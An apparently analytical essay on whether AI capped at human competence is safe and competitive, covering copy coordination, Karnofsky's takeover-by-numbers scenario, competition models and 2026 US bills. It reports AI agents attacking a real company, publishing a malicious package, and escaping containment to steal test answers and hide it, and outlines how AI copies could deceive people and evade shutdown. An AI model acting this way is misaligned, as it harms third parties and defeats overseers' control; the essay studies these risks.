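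The same methods produce copies with the same loyalties. An operator could test one saved state exhaustively in staged situations, then use copies of it to staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. Replacing each copy with a fresh one after it had worked briefly would stop its values from drifting. Shulman pointed out that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

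Human institutions rely on the risk that conspirators will betray one another. Suppose one person in a thousand would betray an employer if given the chance. A staff of a thousand different people has a 63% chance of including at least one traitor, but most of that person's colleagues would report the betrayal. With a thousand copies of one person, the chance of any traitor is only 0.1%, but if there is one, all thousand are traitors and nobody reports them. Careful testing before copying makes this outcome rarer but no less severe.

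Copies can also make the same error without coordinating. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a fictional company in a hacking exercise had the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. Each time, it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The runs made the same error because the same model faced the same situation, although other runs may have gone differently.

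Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies with shared values may still coordinate poorly. He observed that evolution and human history have produced close agreement within a brain or a small team, but much less within a nation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also come to want different things, and detecting these differences could be expensive. Hanson thought property rights and contracts would bring most of the same benefits at lower cost, though he accepted that workers copied from one highly trained original would coordinate somewhat better.

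Hanson's reply counts against a superorganism that runs the whole world, but it is less reassuring about one company. A firm running 10,000 copies of one model is close to the case he accepts. If those copies coordinated even slightly better than people do, safeguards such as having different staff order goods and pay for them would become less reliable.

### Ends that no copy has

A group can do harm that none of its members wants. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. No trader meant to cause a crash, and most people learned of it after it was over.

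Shulman describes a similar but slower process. If anyone can copy a skilled emulation, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of hardware. A line of copies that is even slightly more productive can then outbid the others for computers. Lines whose members accept deletion come to dominate, even if no employer or copy intends this. The same pressure would favor risky changes to the copies' minds that raise output but may alter their values or drive some of them insane. In a 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from simulated brains to intelligent software in general.

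This could happen inside a single laboratory. Suppose managers run a hundred teams of copies, keep the ten with the best scores each week, and start new teams from those ten. After a year, the surviving teams will have whatever habits raise the score, including hiding failures if the score does not penalize it. Every copy might still want to help. Engineers who understood each part of each copy, as Conjecture hoped, would not find the cause in the copies, because the cause is how the managers chose among the teams.

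### Defeating humanity by numbers

In an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems with human-like skills could overthrow humanity if they coordinated to do so, setting aside why they might attack people. He concludes that they could, even if none of them were smarter than a person.

Karnofsky estimates that the first developer of human-level AI could run several hundred million copies, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, so their numbers might grow into the billions. He compares them to a planet full of highly skilled people who want to bring down civilization and can reach it only through the internet, a threat people would be right to worry about.

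Karnofsky thinks the copies would prepare for humans trying to switch them off. They could use promises, threats or deception to recruit people who would rent servers for them, or use a company's own servers while making everything look normal. He also doubts that rival companies' systems would keep one another in check. If the rivals' systems joined in, the outcome would depend on the total strength of AI compared with humanity. Warning signs might come too late, because AIs could act like people in civil wars, who often go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

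The Mythos 5 incident gives some idea of what software can do without a body. The model needed an account on PyPI, a public store of Python software. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email service, registered, and published a malicious package. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, but PyPI's security removed it automatically. Anthropic reported that the break-ins in its first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a human-level ceiling would not have prevented them. Karnofsky's scenario, however, would require copies to succeed at much harder versions of the two tasks this model failed at, getting money and evading security.

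His conclusion also depends heavily on coordination. Systems trained separately by different companies would have less in common than copies of one model, and Hanson's doubts about large groups apply fully to them. The argument does show that capping competence does not protect people if very large numbers of copies turn against them together. Safety at that scale would have to come from the copies' goals, limits on their numbers, or obstacles to their cooperation.

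### Would human values limit the harm?

The commenter who pictured sped-up emulations as a civilization planning its escape thought them less dangerous than other AI. If they kept something close to human values, they might want to escape but would probably not want to kill everyone, since most people would not exterminate humanity if they could.

Another reader objected that this differed from Conjecture's argument, which relies on human-like thinking being easier to contain and doesn't guarantee anything about values. Conjecture's plan to leave out most emotions and desires supports that objection. A system without hatred or ambition might be safer in some ways, but it might also lack the sympathy that stops most people from killing.

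Having human values also does little to guarantee that anyone with overwhelming power will treat others well. People who loved their families have owned slaves and ordered massacres. Harm short of extinction can still be permanent. Karnofsky counts AI systems forcibly containing humanity as defeat, and an emulated civilization might do this for reasons it considered kind.

The reply works best for a simulation of a particular person whom others have good reason to trust. Shulman suggested choosing and testing the first emulations with great care, so that their successors would keep more of their values. He did not expect this to be enough under unrestrained competition, which would favor the most productive copies regardless of how kind they were. The appeal to human values has little force for a CoEm system built from understandable parts, unless engineers decide to put those values in.

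### Limits on the whole system

A defender of the safety bound can accept most of these objections and apply the cap to the whole system instead of to each copy. Operators would limit how fast copies run, how many there are, how long each runs, and how much they share with each other. Each limit restores a familiar condition but makes the system less useful, by an amount that depends on the work.

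A speed limit gives people time to respond. Suppose an operator limits an AI to 10 times human speed instead of running it at 50. If half of a project's time at human speed is spent waiting for people or experiments, the project keeps over 90% of the speed-up. With a tenth spent waiting, it keeps about 60%, and with a hundredth, about a quarter. The limit therefore slows drug development only a little but slows mathematics a great deal. It would also greatly weaken defense against fast attackers.

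Limiting the number of copies reduces output less if large groups of copies work together badly. An operator who cuts 10,000 copies to 100 keeps about a sixth of the output if the parallelization penalty λ is 0.4, as in Microsoft's pandoc experiment, but only 4% if λ is 0.7. However, a limit on each company does not cap the total number of copies, which is Karnofsky's concern. A thousand companies with a thousand copies each would have a million in total.

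A limit on running time could be generous and still useful. Operators might restart each copy from a saved state after a working lifetime of 80,000 hours, which would take 67 days at 50 times human speed. Almost any project that one person has completed would fit within that limit. A limit of one day would make the copies much less useful because, as Yudkowsky objected, they could not master a difficult subject. Hanson similarly expected Shulman's short-lived copies to be much less innovative. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than one that has had time to adapt to it.

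Restarting copies also makes some new kinds of work possible. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other but want to ban a dangerous technology. Each contributes copies to joint inspection teams, which can send only short, public messages and are reset to their saved state after each inspection. Each country can then let the inspectors in without fearing that they will leak its secrets. A capped system that made such treaties enforceable could matter strategically without being fast or running in very many copies.

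These limits can work against one another. Restarting copies prevents drift but also keeps them identical, which lets them fail together or act as one organism. Operators could start from many different originals, but they would have to train each one. A ban on merging what copies learn also helps, because copies with different experience are less likely to share a mistake. The ban keeps copies from pooling rare lessons, but Hanson doubted that operators could easily merge copies that had adapted to different jobs anyway.

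Somebody also has to enforce the limits, including against the copies themselves. A capped system could break a limit on copies by renting a server, which is well within human ability. Governments could restrict both speed and the number of copies by limiting an operator's chips, but they would have to keep lowering that limit as more efficient software let the same chips run more copies.

If operators obeyed every limit and people still checked all finished work, 1,000 copies running day and night at five times human speed would supply 21,900 person-years of work a year. With r at 0.1, about 2,190 full-time overseers could read everything the copies finished. The ratio of work to checking would be ten to one at any speed and with any number of copies.

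Cotra thinks it takes roughly ten times as much labor to double the pace of AI progress. If the same were true of alignment research, and every researcher in the field became an overseer, the field would move about twice as fast, which is just the speedup safety research needed in the earlier illustration. So people may be able to supervise enough capped labor to matter, but this estimate leaves almost no margin. It assumes that overseers catch the important errors in a tenth of the time it took to write the work. Checking a new argument about whether an AI system is safe could easily take half as long as writing it, and the copies would then supply only twice the labor of the people checking them.

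## Competition between capped and unbounded systems

A capped system that people can supervise may still fail to matter if somebody else runs an unbounded one. Vinge argued in 1993 that if designers built rules into the mind of a superhuman machine, any rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than versions without them, and human competition would favor the dangerous versions. He did not expect laws to help, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

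A cap at human competence is a very strict rule, so the argument applies fully to it. But price and timing also help decide a competition. A slightly weaker system that costs half as much may sell better, and a far more capable one is useless if it arrives after the competition is over.

### Three kinds of competitiveness

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it is as able as its rivals at the tasks that matter, cost-competitive if it is as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can have it ready as soon, or not much later. Each is a matter of degree. Performance depends on speed and the number of copies as well as the quality of thinking, so a capped system could partly make up for ordinary reasoning by running fast. But its rivals can also run fast, so this works only if the capped system's owner has more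 hardware or cheaper copies.

A commenter on AI Impacts' *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* preferred to treat performance and cost as a single measure, because buyers can usually get more performance by paying more. Kokotajlo answered that the value of performance relative to cost depends on the contest. In an ordinary economy, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In a struggle between governments, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a discount could keep a capped system competitive in an ordinary economy but not in a struggle between governments.

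Kokotajlo described three scenarios, without claiming that they were the likeliest.

| Scenario | What mostly decides it | Prospects of a capped system |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | Date | Poor, unless people use it early to prevent the takeoff |
| Gradual economic takeover | Cost and performance | Fair if the handicap is small |
| Final conflict | Performance | Poor |

In a sudden takeoff, one laboratory's AI passes a threshold, then improves very quickly and gets much cheaper until its owner can control the future. A rival project loses if it takes 100 days longer, even if its system would be twice as capable at half the price. Kokotajlo thought a somewhat weaker design could still win if it was good enough to start the takeoff. AI capped at human level cannot win this way, because taking off requires exceeding the cap.

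In a gradual takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and no person or company holds most of the power. The most successful designs shape the future, so small handicaps compound over time. If half the economy runs on unbounded systems and grows by 30% a year while the capped half grows by 25%, the capped share falls to 31% after 20 years. With 20% growth, it falls to 17%. Kokotajlo considered it plausible that developers gain little by cutting ethical corners, in which case only extremely intense competition would drive out the careful ones. A slow loss of market share would also give governments time to notice and react.

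The final conflict takes place in a similar economy, but powerful factions spend almost a decade scheming against one another. A poorer faction with better foresight can defeat a richer one, so leaders want the best advisers at almost any price. Capping an AI at human-level competence reduces its usefulness most in this conflict. An AI as shrewd as the best living diplomat would be very useful today, but much less so in a negotiation where the other side's adviser has better foresight. Adding more capped advisers would help only if they could recognize the best plan any of them proposed, which the internet crowd that played Kasparov at chess failed to do at the decisive moment.

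### How large the handicap is

Games allow an exact measurement of the disadvantage. If a player's Elo rating is D points below an opponent's, the player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A chess player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% in games between them, and a player rated 800 points below can expect about 1%. The best chess programs are rated about 850 points above the best humans, so if the two rating scales are comparable, a program capped at the human champion's level would score less than 1% against them.

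Go shows how much a developer can gain by giving up human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely from self-play. After three days of training, it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

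A larger AlphaGo Zero (rated 5185), trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master (rated 4858), a version that had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. The rating formula predicts 87 to 13. But AlphaGo Master was already far better than any person, so this result doesn't show how much a cap at human level would weaken a system. The imitator is the closest to a human-capped system in these tests, and it fell behind fastest.

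Go suits self-play unusually well because a program can play millions of games and immediately determine who won each one. Nobody can score a million legal opinions that quickly and reliably, so imitating people may be much less of a handicap in law than in Go. Mathematics is closer to Go, since a proof checker can verify proofs quickly and reliably.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled a race between AI developers with a formula that has the same form as Elo's. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all the developers. A developer that performs a tenth as well as its only rival has about a 9% chance, the same as a player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent. Against four such rivals, its chance is about 2%. In one of their examples, performance grows with the square root of computing power, so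 a developer would need 100 times as much computing power to close a tenfold gap. A capped developer could not close the gap in competence, because once its AI reaches the ceiling, more computing power only lets it run faster or in more copies.

Treating competition as a race with one winner exaggerates the disadvantage of capped systems in most markets, where the second-best translator still finds work. Price may matter more in those markets. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post said that a developer can bear high building costs more easily than high running costs. Conjecture's slow engineering would make a system more expensive to build, but keeping a person in the loop makes it more expensive to run. If a page takes 13,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, it costs 65 cents at $50 per million tokens, the price implied by Willison's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer paid $60 an hour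 who spends six minutes checking the page adds $6, making it about ten times as expensive. Unbounded systems also need checking, but their owners can choose to skip it.

### Rivals already above the ceiling

Unbounded systems have already passed the human level in some fields. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to do for generations. Better thinking may explain only part of this success, with speed and the number of systems explaining the rest, but a competitor has to contend with all three combined.

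Cryptography may be another such field. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had already called for immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards. In AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than the human experts in *TasteVal*.

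A cap at human level would not yet limit AI in skills where it remains below that level. Even the best agents fall short of professionals on much freelance work, so a system with full human competence in every skill would be more useful in many offices than anything now on sale. But a developer who learned how to raise the weak skills to human level would have no technical reason to cap the strong ones. Vinge was right, at least, that a capped system can do no better on any task than an unbounded one built with the same technology.

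### The objection that it would come too late

Readers of Conjecture's February 2023 post worried at least as much about how long the proposed approach would take to develop as about how well it would perform. One reader with a background in neuroscience liked the approach but expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and expected mainstream machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. The reader estimated that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and guessed that Conjecture had a handful of people and a few million dollars. The reader thought the plan depended on someone else delaying that danger.

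Another reader thought that a project would have to start much earlier to get even within five years of the best AI, and would have liked this one more if Conjecture had announced it seven years before. A further criticism was that the design resembled the hand-built AI of earlier decades, which worked far less well than deep learning.

The most precise version of the objection compares two intervals. The first, g, is the time between the first AI that is very helpful for alignment research and the first that is very dangerous. The second, d, is the delay between that first helpful AI and an equally helpful capped system. The capped system therefore has g − d years to help before the danger arrives. The reader who raised this objection thought g was probably small and d large. If g is two years and d is five, the capped system arrives three years too late. People could use the unbounded system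 for alignment research in the meantime, but they would have to trust advice from a system they could not inspect.

A defender of Conjecture replied with the example of the human genome. The public project to sequence it began in 1990 and Celera, a company, entered in 1998, yet both announced drafts in June 2000. A late entrant can sometimes catch up, but Celera was relying on a faster method, and Conjecture had said that its own was slower.

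The reader's five-year forecast runs until early 2028, so it can't be judged yet. The estimate of Conjecture's prospects looks better supported, since the company closed in 2026 and no human-level system of the kind it proposed is on sale. Conjecture was a fair test of whether a small company could keep up, but it was too small to show much about what a government program could do with the same idea.

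### How a weaker system could still matter

Some jobs have a fixed level of difficulty, and a system that can do them is good enough even if its rivals are more capable. Fixing the weaknesses in internet cryptography is an example. Anthropic and OpenAI said that newer American standards were unaffected, so the remedy is to find every program that uses the old methods, replace those methods and test the result. This is mostly ordinary programming in enormous quantities, and capped AI could do much of it even if it couldn't find the weaknesses itself.

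This works because the new standards should stay hard to break, even for a rival with better AI. In fraud detection, however, a capped examiner that catches every scheme a human would think of may miss those that an unbounded system invents, so the competence needed rises with the rival's ability. The threshold reply therefore holds for defenses that rest on something difficult for every attacker, but not for those that depend on outwitting the attacker.

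Capped AI could also help develop a better successor. In the discussion on AI Impacts, Kokotajlo suggested using an aligned system substantially more capable than a person to solve alignment and then build something better. A capped system would have to get that advantage from speed and numbers. A commenter imagined trillions of safe systems, each able to do only what a person could do with a lot of time. The commenter thought that if the world reached that point without a catastrophe, humanity would probably be out of danger, because the systems would quickly solve ordinary human problems, including the failure to coordinate.

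Reaching that point is the hard part, because nobody can deploy trillions of systems overnight and a rival needs only one dangerous system. The stepping-stone plan requires only that g − d be long enough for the capped systems to finish the work, so it addresses the objection about performance but not the one about timing.

Customers may also pay for predictability. Jensen and colleagues call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax", and note that it can be low or even negative where the market rewards safety. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was capable but prone to crashing, and buyers of AI agents have similar reasons to value safety. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to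 hide their actions.

Suppose an unbounded system saves a hospital $1 million a year more than a capped one but carries a 1% yearly risk of a $200 million accident. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so a hospital that had to pay for the accident would choose the capped system. If the law left patients to bear the loss, the hospital might choose the unbounded one. No customer pays extra to avoid a harm that falls on the whole world, which is the kind of harm the cap is mainly meant to prevent. A human-level system can also hack, so the hospital would be paying for knowledge of how the system behaves, which a cap alone does not provide.

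Finally, developers may hold back their strongest models. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model to prove the Navier–Stokes result, and the cryptographic discoveries also came from unreleased models. If companies don't sell such models, a capped product competes for customers only with the weaker ones on sale. Kokotajlo noted that if there are only a few major projects and all are responsible, a safer design may win even though somebody could have built a riskier one sooner.

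A model that is never released to the public can still find flaws, prove theorems and do AI research for its owner. Withholding models therefore helps capped systems in a gradual economic takeover but does little in the other two scenarios. It also depends on promises. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. In the office's view, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. Sanders wants a ban and has reason to judge the companies harshly, but a promise that each company interprets for itself gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

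### Paying for safety or making it compulsory

A government could help a capped developer without restricting other developers. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and a large enough subsidy to one of them can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The subsidized developer gets so far ahead that it can devote much of its computing power to safety. A smaller subsidy may backfire. In the model, subsidizing a developer that was only somewhat more careful than its competitors often lowered safety, because it made the race closer.

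For identical developers, making computing more expensive for everyone improves safety only if gains in performance make safety sufficiently harder to achieve. The model assumes that the prize for winning stays the same however capable the winner's system is. A capped developer fits the model poorly because no subsidy would let it exceed the cap. It would probably need a limit on its rivals instead.

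Three American proposals would impose such limits in quite different ways.

| Proposal | What it would limit | How officials would check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* | Computation used to train and run AI | Security features in chips, company reports, licenses | A plan without legal force |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and AI with "precursor" traits | A new federal department that reviews plans and monitors systems | Introduced in September, not law |
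| SAFE AI Act | How fast capabilities grow, if the regulator requires it | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

### A limit on computation

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* details Aguirre's plan. Governments would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ operations, and the rate at which a system runs to 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 100,000 of them at full speed would reach the rate limit and use up the total in 116 days.

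The rate limit matters for the dilemma because it restricts the speed and number of a system's copies as well as their competence, provided it covers all the connected copies together. It is hard to tell how tight these restrictions would be. If human thought takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess, the limit would allow the equivalent of 100,000 people thinking at normal speed. A language model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the limit would allow about 15 million copies of it running at Epoch AI's rate for human thought.

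Officials would check compliance mainly through the chips. Modern phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software, and Aguirre would use similar features to make AI chips report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless the authorities renewed a license. Only a few large companies supply such chips, so inspectors would not need to monitor every programmer. Developers would report any model that used more than 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second. They would also face strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient guarantees of safety and control.

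The computing limit is a backstop against superintelligence and doesn't cap AI at human level. Aguirre concedes that unless the limit is quite low, it probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, and that it will become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. By one estimate from the debate over fast AI researchers, progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability a thousandfold in a little over four years. To hold ability constant for that long, governments would have to lower the limit from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁴, which is below the level at which developers would have to report a model.

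### A ban that would catch capped systems too

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to a summary of the bill, the term includes any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill would outlaw a human-bounded system with every ordinary human skill, because such a system matches human performance by design.

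The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and argues that by the sponsors' own description this covers systems already in use. The bill would therefore ban a capped system that could deceive people as well as a human can, or one that could do an AI researcher's job. The systems it would still allow are closer to those in Mateusz's Goldilocks zone, which lack particular dangerous skills, than to human-level AI.

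The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. The bans would also apply to systems that a company uses only internally, so withholding a model from release would not exempt it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

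Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar now wants the next Congress to pass a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. *Reason* points out that the September bill uses that term once and never defines it. Depending on the definition, a narrow ban could stop capped systems only from doing AI research. If the ban covered the alignment work Conjecture had in mind, it would remove much of the reason to think these systems matter strategically.

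### A limit on the pace

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their AI safety legislation in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By early December, it had become a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

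Such a limit would slow the development of unbounded systems without capping their capability. It could still help a capped project by lengthening g, the time between the first very helpful AI and the first very dangerous one. If g is two years without the law, and the law slows progress to a third of its pace, g becomes six years. A capped system that arrives five years after the first very helpful AI would then have one year to be useful before the first very dangerous one.

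A twofold limit on speed-up would be difficult to enforce. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied so much with the method that a company accused of exceeding the limit could easily find a defensible analysis that put it below. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. If the leading models' efficiency at choosing AI experiments kept doubling every three months, it would rise 64-fold in that time.

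Both bills would bind only developers within reach of American law, so they are open to Vinge's objection that somebody else would go ahead. Roll Call reports that people in the industry and elsewhere made the same complaint about a domestic pause without an international agreement. The ban bill would direct the new department to seek such agreements, and Aguirre's plan depends on the United States and China each deciding not to build superintelligence and verifying that the other complies. President Trump, by contrast, has condemned a "globalist scheme to control" AI and declared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His claim resembles Kokotajlo's sudden takeoff, in which a capped system does badly. If the leaders of both countries believe it, neither will readily accept a limit unless it can check that the other is complying.

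### What a cap adds once rivals must obey one

If every developer had to obey an effective limit, the limit rather than capped AI would remove the danger from unbounded rivals. Capped AI would contribute only what it added to a world that already had the limit, which may be little. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* would permit general systems at human but not superhuman level, and suggests that people may lose surprisingly little by stopping there. But it also argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and needs good tools for them, not a server farm of a million digital geniuses. This restates premise 2 of the dilemma, that capped AI adds little that hiring people would not.

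The case for capped AI is stronger if the limit is temporary. Aguirre expects a limit on computing to be temporary unless governments keep tightening it. Ten years might be too short for people to finish the safety work by themselves, but long enough if closely supervised capped systems helped them. Those systems would then be useful even though they depended on a legal limit.

Capped AI could also make governments more willing to limit AI capabilities. When they agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, it helped that manufacturers expected to sell substitutes. A working capped system would show voters and investors which benefits of AI they could keep under a limit. However, the substitute chemicals did nearly the same job as the banned ones, while capped AI by definition does less than unbounded AI on tasks where the ceiling matters.

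Permitting capped systems also makes a limit harder to enforce, because they need many of the same chips and skilled staff as unbounded ones. A company that has trained an unbounded model and hidden some of its abilities could restore them quickly in a crisis. The ban bill's phrase about systems that somebody could "easily" modify therefore has a sensible purpose, even though the rest of the definition is too broad for human-bounded AI. Conjecture's design might be harder to convert, since it would leave out the dangerous abilities and engineers would have to build them first.
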